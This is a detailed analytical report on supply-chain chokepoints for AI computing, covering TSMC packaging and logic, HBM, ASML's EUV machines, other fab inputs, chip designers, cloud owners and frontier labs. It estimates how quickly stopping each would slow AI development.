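The scarce input shifted from CoWoS packaging to memory, a change the annual averages don't show. The four designers used 98 or 99 percent of CoWoS capacity around the turn of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity, and the designers' share fell to about 85 percent. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025, as newer chips carried more memory and US export controls cut off Chinese buyers.

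The number of chips is the weakest part of the estimate, because an error in assumed prices or product mix affects every share. Epoch AI also had to guess what Nvidia's and AMD's inventories contain, and it left out stocks held for Google and Amazon. The annual figures are more reliable than the quarterly ones, which depend on exactly when each chip used its components. Outside estimates are close to Epoch AI's. TrendForce, for example, puts Nvidia's share of HBM at 68 percent. For CoWoS, Epoch AI compared its results with SemiWiki's shares, but this check is not fully independent because its capacity numbers came partly from SemiWiki.

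The study's totals exclude designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, so AI's real share of HBM and CoWoS was probably higher. Such errors are too small to explain the gap between those shares and AI's share of advanced logic wafers. Even if the logic share were twice as high, four-fifths of advanced wafers would have gone to other uses. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than the four designers' accelerators did.

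Stopping HBM production or CoWoS packaging in 2025 would have ended most production of AI accelerators but left phones and ordinary computers nearly unaffected. Stopping all of TSMC's advanced logic fabs would have disrupted phones and computers as well.

### Logic is becoming an AI business too

This contrast is fading because the main AI accelerators are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer generation. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of that generation's output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Phone makers are moving to 2-nanometer chips, partly because they planned to and partly because they cannot get enough 3-nanometer wafers. If TSMC gave AI a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin processors, provided there was enough memory and packaging.

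The 10 and 60 percent figures measure different things, so AI's share of advanced logic did not jump that much in a year. Epoch AI's 10 percent is the share of all 3- and 5-nanometer wafers used for four designers' accelerators. Chiam and colleagues' 60 percent is a share of 3-nanometer wafers only, and it also includes the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI servers. By Epoch AI's counts, 3-nanometer wafers made up about 37 percent of the combined total in 2025. If that proportion held in 2026, AI's 60 percent would equal about 22 percent of the combined total, not counting accelerators still on the 5-nanometer generation, such as Blackwell.

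Stopping TSMC's 3-nanometer lines in 2027 would therefore mainly affect AI, while stopping its 2-nanometer lines as well would still affect new phones. Advanced packaging is becoming less specific to AI, because two server processors, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, will also use it, although many Vera chips will go into AI systems.

### How soon a stop takes effect

An AI chip's components are used weeks or months before it ships. Epoch AI first estimated that logic fabrication takes place about 16 weeks before shipment and packaging about eight. Its revised method counts from when a wafer leaves the fab, about 10 weeks before shipment. A wafer spends around three months in the fab, so fabrication starts about 23 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and the 16-week mark falls roughly in the middle of fabrication.

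The delay therefore depends on whether a company merely takes in no new work or also abandons what it has begun.

| What stops | How long accelerators keep shipping |
|---|---|
| TSMC starts no new logic wafers but finishes those in the fab | About 23 weeks |
| TSMC abandons the wafers in its fabs | About 10 weeks |
| Memory makers deliver no more HBM | About 8 weeks, plus buyers' stocks |
| Packagers accept no new chips but finish those in progress | About 8 weeks |
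| Packagers abandon all work in progress | Until finished stocks run out |

Inventories would extend these times a little. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. About $1.4 billion of that would be HBM under Epoch AI's assumptions about the mix, enough for two or three weeks of production. Stocks of finished chips can matter more, and Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025.

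Stopping packaging would halt shipments the soonest, but it would also be the easiest stop to undo. If TSMC's fabs kept running in the meantime, processors would pile up, and packagers could turn them into accelerators once the stop ended. If the fabs themselves had stopped, it would take about five months once they restarted for new wafers to become finished accelerators. The effect on the world's total computing power would take longer to show.

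### Who else could package AI chips

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, and estimates conflict. For 2026, Tom's Hardware cites a TrendForce figure of just over 106,000 wafers a month, while TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* cites a figure from the Taiwanese press of 130,000 by the end of the year. For 2027, financial analysts quoted in 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* expected 180,000 by December. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a minimum of 200,000, and TrendForce cites a target of 227,000.

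Part of the disagreement comes from mixing targets with forecasts and yearly averages with year-end levels. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need an average of 180,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. TSMC could meet that demand if its monthly capacity grew steadily from 130,000 to about 230,000 wafers during the year. If capacity reached only 180,000 by December, TSMC would fall about one-seventh short of the year's demand. Counterpoint Research's estimate for 2027 is between these two cases, with a shortfall of about 10 percent, down from 20 percent in 2026 (Asianet Newsable's *TSMC Taps GlobalFoundries In $2B AI Chip Deal*).

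Whichever figure is right, packaging capacity can grow much faster than logic capacity. TSMC's packaging capacity rose almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Chen reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, while a new logic fab takes two to three years to build. A rival that already had a suitable building could therefore replace lost packaging sooner than lost processors.

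Intel offers the main alternative. Its EMIB technology replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges, embedded in the organic substrate under the edges of neighboring chips. This should cost less, but the substrate's coarser wiring limits performance. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges to improve the power supply. The first customers have finished designs for EMIB-T, and Intel plans to increase production in 2027, according to Hardwareluxx's *Intel Foundry konkretisiert EMIB-T*.

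Google has reportedly chosen Intel's EMIB-T packaging for its next TPU (Shilov, 2026, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*). TrendForce expects Google to start using it in 2027, while DIGITIMES expects it to start in the first half of 2028. In November 2026, Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to EMIB for its own chips, but it did not name the chips or specify the volume (Tom's Hardware, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). Taiwanese analysts estimate that Intel's EMIB-T capacity will equal 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028, according to TecnoAndroid.

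Companies that specialize in packaging and testing other firms' chips can do similar work. Nvidia has already turned to one of them, the American company Amkor, to package H200s for China. DIGITIMES expects the Taiwanese company ASE to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and Amkor 20,000. With Intel included, the total would be 80,000 to 85,000 wafers a month, a little under half of what TSMC's customers are expected to need.

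Much less of this capacity would be available if TSMC stopped packaging. ASE and Amkor are expanding largely to serve Venice and Vera, which TSMC has no room for. Their methods also differ from CoWoS, so designers would have to adapt and requalify their accelerators. DIGITIMES still expects TSMC to package 85.8 percent of the 26 million high-end accelerators it forecasts for 2027. A Taiwanese government order would also apply to ASE's plants in Taiwan, but not to Intel's in Malaysia.

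A new American source of interposers will do less to create an alternative than its $2 billion cost suggests. GlobalFoundries (2026) has agreed to make them in Malta, New York, as TSMC's subcontractor, tailoring them to particular chips. Volume production will start to rise in the first half of 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*, someone else must still attach the processor and memory, mount them on a substrate and test the result.

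Amkor's planned packaging plant in Arizona should open in 2028 and TSMC's in 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*. Processors made in Arizona would then no longer have to travel to Taiwan for packaging, although most of their memory would still come from South Korean companies.

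## Lithography machines and other inputs to chip factories

TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron all buy their EUV lithography machines from one company, ASML in the Netherlands. A stop by ASML would therefore affect both processors and memory, in Taiwan, South Korea and Arizona. It would also affect chips for phones and ordinary computers, because an EUV machine prints whatever mask a fab loads into it. How quickly chip production would fall depends on whether ASML stopped selling machines, stopped servicing them or switched them off.

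### What an EUV machine does

ASML's *Strategic report* gives the formula for the smallest structure that a lithography machine can print:

smallest structure = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ depends on the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometers and have an aperture of 1.35. If k₁ is 0.3, they can print structures of about 43 nanometers. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. At the same k₁, a standard EUV machine, with an aperture of 0.33, can print structures of about 12 nanometers, and ASML's newest type, High-NA, with an aperture of 0.55, can print structures of about 7 nanometers.

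DUV machines can print finer patterns than the formula suggests if the fab splits one layer among several masks. Each extra mask adds steps and chances for defects, whereas EUV usually needs only one exposure per layer. Fabs therefore use EUV for the finest layers and DUV for the rest. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026) that a 3-nanometer wafer has about 70 lithography layers, of which 20 need EUV.

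EUV light is hard to produce and steer. The light source releases droplets of tin and hits each one with a laser three times, twice to shape it and once to make it emit EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask and wafer move quickly in opposite directions, yet successive layers must line up to within about 3 nanometers.

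### Why ASML has no competitor

ASML introduced its standard EUV platform in 2013, but chipmakers began using it for mass production only around 2020. A competitor would also need years to turn a working machine into a reliable one. Patel expects China to have working machines by 2030, but not to be making many of them by then.

It would also need suppliers that hardly exist outside ASML's network. Carl Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors, about 18 for each machine by Patel's count, and a slight flaw in a mirror's curve or coating can spoil the image. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work. The light source comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, and the stage that moves the mask comes from Connecticut. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, and rebuilds and tests it there, which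 takes many months.

Like the Netherlands, Germany and the United States could each stop the production of EUV machines. Germany could cut off the supply of mirrors and the United States the supply of light sources, and ASML needs both to finish a machine.

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, including four High-NA machines, up from 44 EUV machines in 2024, according to its *Financial performance*. In July 2026, ASML (2026) estimated that it could make around 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to raise capacity by 30 percent for 2027, to about 85 machines, and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, to about 110. By October, ASML expected demand to exceed even this expanded capacity, and some customers were already asking about machines for 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

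ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts the price of a standard machine at €170 million to €200 million and a High-NA machine at about €350 million. These prices look too low for recent sales. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts EUV sales for 2025 at €11.6 billion. Subtracting four High-NA machines at €350 million each leaves about €230 million for each of the other 44.

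An internal ASML presentation from June 2026 reportedly listed 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. About 95 percent of all the systems ASML has sold in 30 years, most of them older types, are still in use.

### Three ways to stop at ASML

| What ASML does | What happens in the fabs | How long chip output continues |
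|---|---|---|
| Sells no new EUV machines | Installed machines keep printing | For years, at about the level already reached |
| Also withholds service and spare parts | Machines fail one after another | Unknown; output probably shrinks over weeks or months |
| Disables machines remotely | EUV printing stops at once | About two to five months, while work in progress becomes finished accelerators |

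### Stopping sales: from machines to gigawatts

Patel argues that lithography will become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029, because ASML's output can grow only slowly. To show how tight the limit is, he works out how many EUV machines it takes to supply one gigawatt of data center capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips:

1. The processors need about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer logic. At 20 EUV exposures each, that makes 1.1 million exposures.
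2. Another 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometer logic and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time manages about 590,000 exposures a year.
4. Two million exposures therefore take about 3.4 machines working for a year. Patel rounds this to 3.5.

He estimates that each machine costs $300 million to $400 million, so these machines cost about $1.2 billion in total. The data center they supply costs about $50 billion, and the same machines can supply another one the next year.

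Patel expects about 700 EUV machines to exist by the end of 2030. If they made only AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts of them a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt a week, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

Patel's weakest assumption is the speed of the machines, which he puts at 75 wafers an hour. ASML rates its current model at 220, almost three times as fast. At that speed, 1.2 machines would be enough for a gigawatt, and 700 machines could supply about 600 gigawatts. Machines in real fabs run slower, since many are older and difficult layers need more light, but Patel does not explain how he arrived at his figure. He also leaves out future gains in speed, and ASML is now expanding production faster than he assumed in March. It may reach 110 machines a year in 2028, while he expected a little over 100 by the end of the decade.

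The same arithmetic shows what a ban on new sales would do. Suppose ASML delivers its last EUV machine at the end of 2026, when about 345 are running. Assume that without the ban it would have delivered 85 in 2027 and 110 in each of the next three years, and that no machines are retired.

| End of year | Machines without a ban | Machines with a ban | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 430 | 345 | 20% |
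| 2028 | 540 | 345 | 36% |
| 2030 | 760 | 345 | 55% |

At Patel's figure of 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the frozen fleet could still supply up to 99 gigawatts of AI chips a year, compared with about 217 for the larger fleet in 2030. The effect in 2027 would be even smaller than the table shows, because machines delivered late in the year would print little before the year ended.

The shortfall would also outlast the ban. If sales resumed after 2030, ASML would need almost four years at 110 machines a year to deliver the missing 415. It would need longer if Zeiss and other suppliers had laid off their specialists during the ban.

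AI computing could keep growing for a while under such a ban. Chipmakers could use more of their EUV exposures for AI chips and make fewer phone processors. Better chip designs would get more computing out of each wafer. ASML also sells upgrades for installed machines, and its current model is 37 percent faster than the previous one, so a ban that allowed upgrades would still let chipmakers increase output substantially.

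Older fabs could also help get around the limit, because they can make 7-nanometer chips with DUV machines alone. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 5,000 trillion for Rubin. Patel thinks the real disadvantage is larger, because big models run on many chips at once and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Spreading the work over more, weaker chips therefore wastes time and power.

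As evidence, Patel cites two Chinese models that run about 20 times faster on Nvidia's Blackwell chips than on its older Hopper chips when serving users at typical speeds. But both chips belong to the same process generation, so the difference comes from chip design and networking. He concedes that designers could carry some of those improvements over to a new 7-nanometer chip. Older fabs could therefore soften the effect of a ban on EUV sales, though this would take a lot of electricity and hardware.

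The Dutch government can impose such a ban because ASML needs its permission to export advanced machines. The Chinese foundry SMIC bought one EUV machine, but under American pressure the government did not renew the export license, and the machine is still in the Netherlands, as Tom's Hardware reports. Around the end of 2023, the government also partly revoked a license for DUV machines that ASML was about to ship to China, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). Denying machines to TSMC would be a far bigger step, since Taiwan accounted for 32 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026.

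### Stopping service and spare parts

EUV machines need so much upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, according to unnamed people quoted in *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a 2024 Bloomberg story published in the Bangkok Post. In June 2026, ASML denied that China could be running one in secret, saying the machines need constant servicing (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

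Neither account gives a timeframe for "quickly". Some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves, and they could also take parts from broken machines to keep others running, so production would shrink gradually. If a tenth of the remaining machines failed each month, for instance, half would be out of action after about seven months. ASML has not published the actual failure rate, which could be much higher or lower.

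Governments already restrict the servicing of chipmaking equipment. In 2024, the Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that its licensing rules for less advanced chipmaking equipment would also cover servicing and specific spare parts. American rules apply to parts made in the United States. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said the company could still service a limited number of restricted machines in China, but without American parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*.

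The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in October 2026, would go further. It could require a license to maintain advanced machines that certain Chinese customers already own, and officials would normally refuse the license. If allies did not adopt similar rules in time, the United States could apply its own to their companies. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objected to the United States applying its rules abroad in this way in Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), a written parliamentary exchange. The bill targets China, but a government that wanted to stop TSMC could use the same method.

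### Can ASML switch the machines off?

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Two unnamed sources said that after American officials raised concerns, ASML assured Dutch officials it could do this. TSMC gave the same assurance, according to NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024). ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Mark Liu, a former chairman of TSMC, had earlier told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable", without saying how.

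Neither ASML nor the Dutch government appears to have confirmed the report since. The closest support is the internal presentation of June 2026, which reportedly says that EUV machines communicate with ASML continuously and that the company can detect interruptions and lost connections. This shows that ASML can monitor the machines, but not that it can stop them. In July, Sjoerdsma answered parliamentary questions about the alleged machine in China, but the questions did not concern remote disabling (*Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026).

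If the ability exists, a fab might escape it by cutting the connection beforehand, although ASML would notice and could then withhold parts. It is unclear whether ASML could switch a machine back on remotely or would have to send engineers. After a shutdown, wafers that had already received their last EUV exposure could go through the remaining steps, so finished accelerators would keep arriving for some months.

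### Software, materials and gases

Chip factories and designers depend on other concentrated suppliers too, but most would make weaker chokepoints than ASML.

**Design software.** Siemens and two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, supply most of the software that engineers use to lay out and check advanced chips. The US government restricted their sales to China in late May 2025 and lifted the restrictions in early July, too soon to show how long designers could manage without the software. A longer stop would delay new designs, but fabs could keep making chips from masks they already had.

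**Photoresist.** Japanese companies make most of the photoresist (light-sensitive film) used in EUV lithography, and it can be stored for only a limited time. This makes it the strongest chokepoint of the group. But when Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea in 2019, Samsung kept its fabs running, partly with photoresist from a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium. An effective cutoff would also have to cover Japanese-owned plants abroad.

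**Wafers.** Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the world's silicon wafers. Producers in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea make most of the rest, and chipmakers keep wafers in stock, so Japan could cause a shortage but could not stop chip production completely.

**High-purity quartz.** Wafer makers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and much of the purest quartz comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene halted both companies that mine it there in September 2024. They resumed work within weeks, and stocks further down the supply chain prevented a serious interruption in chipmaking.

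**Helium.** Fabs use helium to cool wafers and to keep out reactive gases. Qatar supplies roughly 30 percent of the world's helium and ships it through the Strait of Hormuz, so closing the strait cuts off that supply. Large stockpiles are difficult to keep because liquid helium slowly boils away. But the United States produces more helium than Qatar, fabs can recycle part of what they use, and chipmakers can outbid most other buyers. A shortage would therefore probably raise chipmakers' costs before it halted production.

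## What frontier labs control, and what they get from chip designers and cloud companies

Foundries, memory makers and toolmakers determine how many AI chips exist. Designers such as Nvidia decide who can buy them, cloud companies own most of them, and frontier labs mostly rent them. If a lab stops training, the chips it rents still exist, and competitors may reach its level within months. But labs' orders pay for new chips, so a long pause could eventually slow chip production.

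### Who designs the chips

Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's estimates from January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from its own TPUs. Those TPUs therefore make up roughly 19 percent of the world total. Amazon's Trainium chips, AMD's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips account for most of the rest.

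When chips are scarce, a designer can choose which customers to serve first. Four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data center revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

If Nvidia stopped selling chips, the shortage would be severe but shorter than one caused by TSMC, because nobody would have to build a new fab. Nvidia's suppliers could offer its large share of HBM and packaging capacity to Google, Amazon and AMD, which already have designs in production. Making the chips would take about five months, and many customers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, so the shortage would probably last at least half a year.

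The US government, however, could stop nearly all the important designers at once. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are American, and so is Broadcom, which helps Google develop its TPUs.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five large cloud and internet companies, led by Google, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

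These owners rent chips to customers, supply their own AI labs and run products such as advertising systems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not say which use is largest. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that specializes in AI data centers. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google.

Anthropic rents some of its computing capacity from competitors. In 2026, SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's lab xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

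A cloud company could stop a lab almost immediately by cutting off its access. Anthropic warns investors that its business could suffer if the compute it gets from others is "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. But Amazon and Google would also hurt themselves by doing this. Amazon owns roughly 9 percent of Anthropic, and sales through cloud companies made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

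Epoch AI estimates how much compute the five largest labs used in December 2025, whoever owned it. The last column compares this with the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range | Share of world compute in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
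| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five labs had about 38 percent, assuming new chips take three months to install. If installation takes six months, fewer chips were running, and the labs' share was about 50 percent. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because their parent companies don't publish how much compute they give their labs.

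OpenAI and Anthropic are quickly increasing their share of the world's compute. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel says OpenAI started 2026 with two gigawatts and Anthropic with less, and that both will end the year above five. He estimates that they are taking about 30 percent of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50 percent in 2027. His 2026 figures are slightly inconsistent, because adding six or seven of the 30 gigawatts he expects worldwide would give the two labs a little over a fifth. To reach 30 percent, each would have to end the year with more than six gigawatts.

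### What labs have that others lack

If a cloud company took back its chips from OpenAI or Anthropic, it might host copies of the lab's finished models, but it would lack most of the knowledge needed to train better ones.

Patel says labs have used about 50 percent of their compute for research, 10 percent for developing the actual models and 40 percent for serving users. In research, they test new data mixtures, model architectures and training settings, and they keep many of the results secret.

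According to Patel, the main training run of Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. A lab with two gigawatts would need at most a tenth of its chips for such a run. A competitor that already knew the right method could therefore train a similar model with far less compute than Anthropic needed to find that method.

Anthropic also spends heavily on research. The prospectus for its stock market listing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent of this went to serving paying customers, and at least 66 percent to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A year earlier, up to 44 percent had gone to serving customers.

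Skilled researchers are scarce too, and in 2025 Meta offered some of them very large pay packages. Labs have little control over them, because researchers who disagree with a pause can leave for a company that continues development.

Labs also earn more from each chip than most other users. Renting a megawatt of compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year, Patel says, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. Companies that run free open-weight models can also cover their costs, but they make less profit, so OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid them for scarce chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

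### How soon others could catch up

Frontier labs pass most of the five tests for a chokepoint. Few companies train the most capable models, a pause would affect little besides AI, and the United States has authority over all five labs in the table. A pause would take effect slowly, because existing models would keep running and users would notice only that no better ones appeared. The labs' main weakness as a chokepoint is that others could replace them quickly.

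If a single lab paused, its American competitors could take over its customers at once, since many of them can switch easily. Microsoft offers more than 11,000 models through its cloud service, and the number of its customers who build with models from several developers rose fivefold in the first half of 2026.

If all the American labs paused, the effect would depend on how far behind the others are. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The two averages differ partly because Meta, an American company, released some of the strongest open-weight models in the earlier years.

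Both estimates are about a year old and compare only released models. The real gap may be larger, because labs don't release some of their best models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt, estimates that a pause in the United States alone would gain about six months.

### Are labs replaceable and foundries not?

The case for targeting foundries instead of labs has four premises:

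1. Other developers can match the leading labs' models within months.
2. Some of them would continue while the leading labs paused.
3. They would have enough chips to do so.
4. Nobody could match TSMC's output for years.

If all four are true, a pause by the leading labs would delay AI by months, while a stop at TSMC would restrict chip supply for years.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because seven months is how long followers take to catch up when they have leaders to learn from. Followers can read the leaders' papers, hire their staff, train on their models' answers and see which goals are achievable. Once they had caught up with the paused labs, they would have to find the next improvements themselves.

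Suppose Chinese labs are seven months behind when American labs begin a two-year pause. If the Chinese labs keep their old pace, they reach the American level after seven months and advance for another 17. The frontier would have advanced by 24 months without the pause, so the pause delays it by seven months. But if the Chinese labs move at half speed once they have no one to copy, they make only 8.5 months of progress in the remaining 17, and the delay grows to 15.5 months.

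Nobody knows how much Chinese labs would slow down on their own. Patel says the leading ones, except ByteDance's, have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, compared with more than five gigawatts for Anthropic at the end of 2026. He thinks this difference has not mattered much so far. Chinese labs could continue at a good pace if they keep up because they are more efficient, but if they do so mainly by copying, they would have to do their own research with less than a twenty-fifth of Anthropic's capacity. In either case, existing American models would help them by writing code and running experiments.

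Whether others would continue during a pause depends on their governments. Patel expects China to speed up AI development. If a pause also bound Chinese labs, it would take longer for anyone to overtake the labs that paused, but such a pause would need an agreement between the United States and China.

The third premise depends on what happens to the paused labs' chips. Cloud companies would like to rent them to other developers, who could then train on them. But a lab that has already paid for the capacity could leave it idle or use it to serve more customers. Google's TPUs would also be harder to rent out again than Nvidia's GPUs, because fewer developers have software for them.

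TSMC would be harder to replace than a lab. But if TSMC stopped production, labs would still have all their installed chips, so AI could be delayed for much less time than the years it would take to replace TSMC.

### How much chip demand depends on two labs

Labs can also influence chip production through their spending. Cloud companies buy chips partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to rent them. The two labs account for much of the backlog that cloud companies report, which is signed contracts that have not yet become revenue.

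Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google had a combined backlog of about $2.5 trillion, according to *Oracle Aktie fällt unter 100 Dollar* (2026). The article cites an October chart by the market observer Oguz Erkan, who attributes $785 billion of the backlog to OpenAI and $330 billion to Anthropic, together about 45 percent. Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* reports separate estimates by the investment bank Jefferies for the second quarter of 2026.

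| Cloud company | Backlog | Two labs' share of backlog, Erkan | Two labs' share of backlog, Jefferies | Two labs' share of cloud revenue, Jefferies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | 46% | 30–40% | 25% (Azure) |
| Oracle | $664 billion | 51% (OpenAI alone) | No estimate | No estimate |
| Amazon | $578 billion | 46% | 45–50% | 6% |
| Google | $561 billion | 36% (Anthropic alone) | 40% | 45% |

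The cloud companies don't publish these shares, but they can be partly checked against Anthropic's prospectus. It lists minimum payments of $110 billion to Amazon, or 19 percent of Amazon's backlog, and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, or 7 percent of Microsoft's. Erkan's chart gives 17 percent for Amazon and about 4 percent for Microsoft. For Google, the prospectus lists a minimum of $114.5 billion, or 20 percent, compared with 36 percent in Erkan's chart. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031, which may explain part of the difference.

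The two labs brought in only about 6 percent of Amazon's cloud revenue in the second quarter but make up nearly half of its backlog. Amazon must still install much of the hardware for these contracts, so the labs' commitments matter more for future chip purchases than their current spending suggests.

Other customers also have large orders. Microsoft's backlog grew by $51 billion in the June quarter, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. The investment newsletter techstock01 reports in *Microsoft* that all of this growth came from customers other than frontier labs.

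The labs' commitments are also far larger than their income. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, roughly 15 times its annualized revenue in late November, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock*. Anthropic's commitments, some of which run until 2045, total $895.4 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Corey Quinn, an expert on cloud contracts quoted in Mint's *Anthropic IPO*, thinks Anthropic will almost certainly renegotiate its ten-year deal with Amazon.

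### What would remain if only training stopped

Labs could still serve users during a development pause. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. At Anthropic, serving paying and free users together took at most about a third of compute in the first half of 2026.

If the same proportions applied to future contracts, research and training would account for about $390 billion of OpenAI's backlog and $220 billion of Anthropic's. That total would be about $610 billion, or a quarter of the four cloud companies' backlog. The rest would come from serving the labs' users and from other customers.

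If the two labs take 30 percent of the compute added in 2026 and use half to two thirds of it for research and training, pausing that work would remove the need for 15 to 20 percent of the year's new chips. If their share is 45 percent in 2027, the reduction would be 22 to 30 percent.

The actual drop in orders would probably be smaller at first. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so it could use many of the freed chips to serve them. Other companies are also waiting for chips, so a pause might shorten the queue for some time before any production line went idle.

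Contracts would also slow the decline. In September 2026, when Anthropic's commitments stood at $518 billion, about 80 percent of the sum was non-cancelable or due regardless of use. Its largest contracts, as Tom's Hardware describes them, give it few ways out:

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
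| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Until 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Until 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Until 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract or for capacity it has not delivered |

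A pause would affect SpaceX first. Anthropic pays it about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either company can give the 90-day notice.

A long pause would have a larger effect, because labs would have little reason to sign new contracts. Patel expects a lab's revenue per megawatt to stall or fall if it cannot release better models, since competitors then catch up. The labs' spending plans depend on revenue growing 20- to 30-fold by 2029, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. The labs would be unlikely to grow that much by selling their 2026 models.

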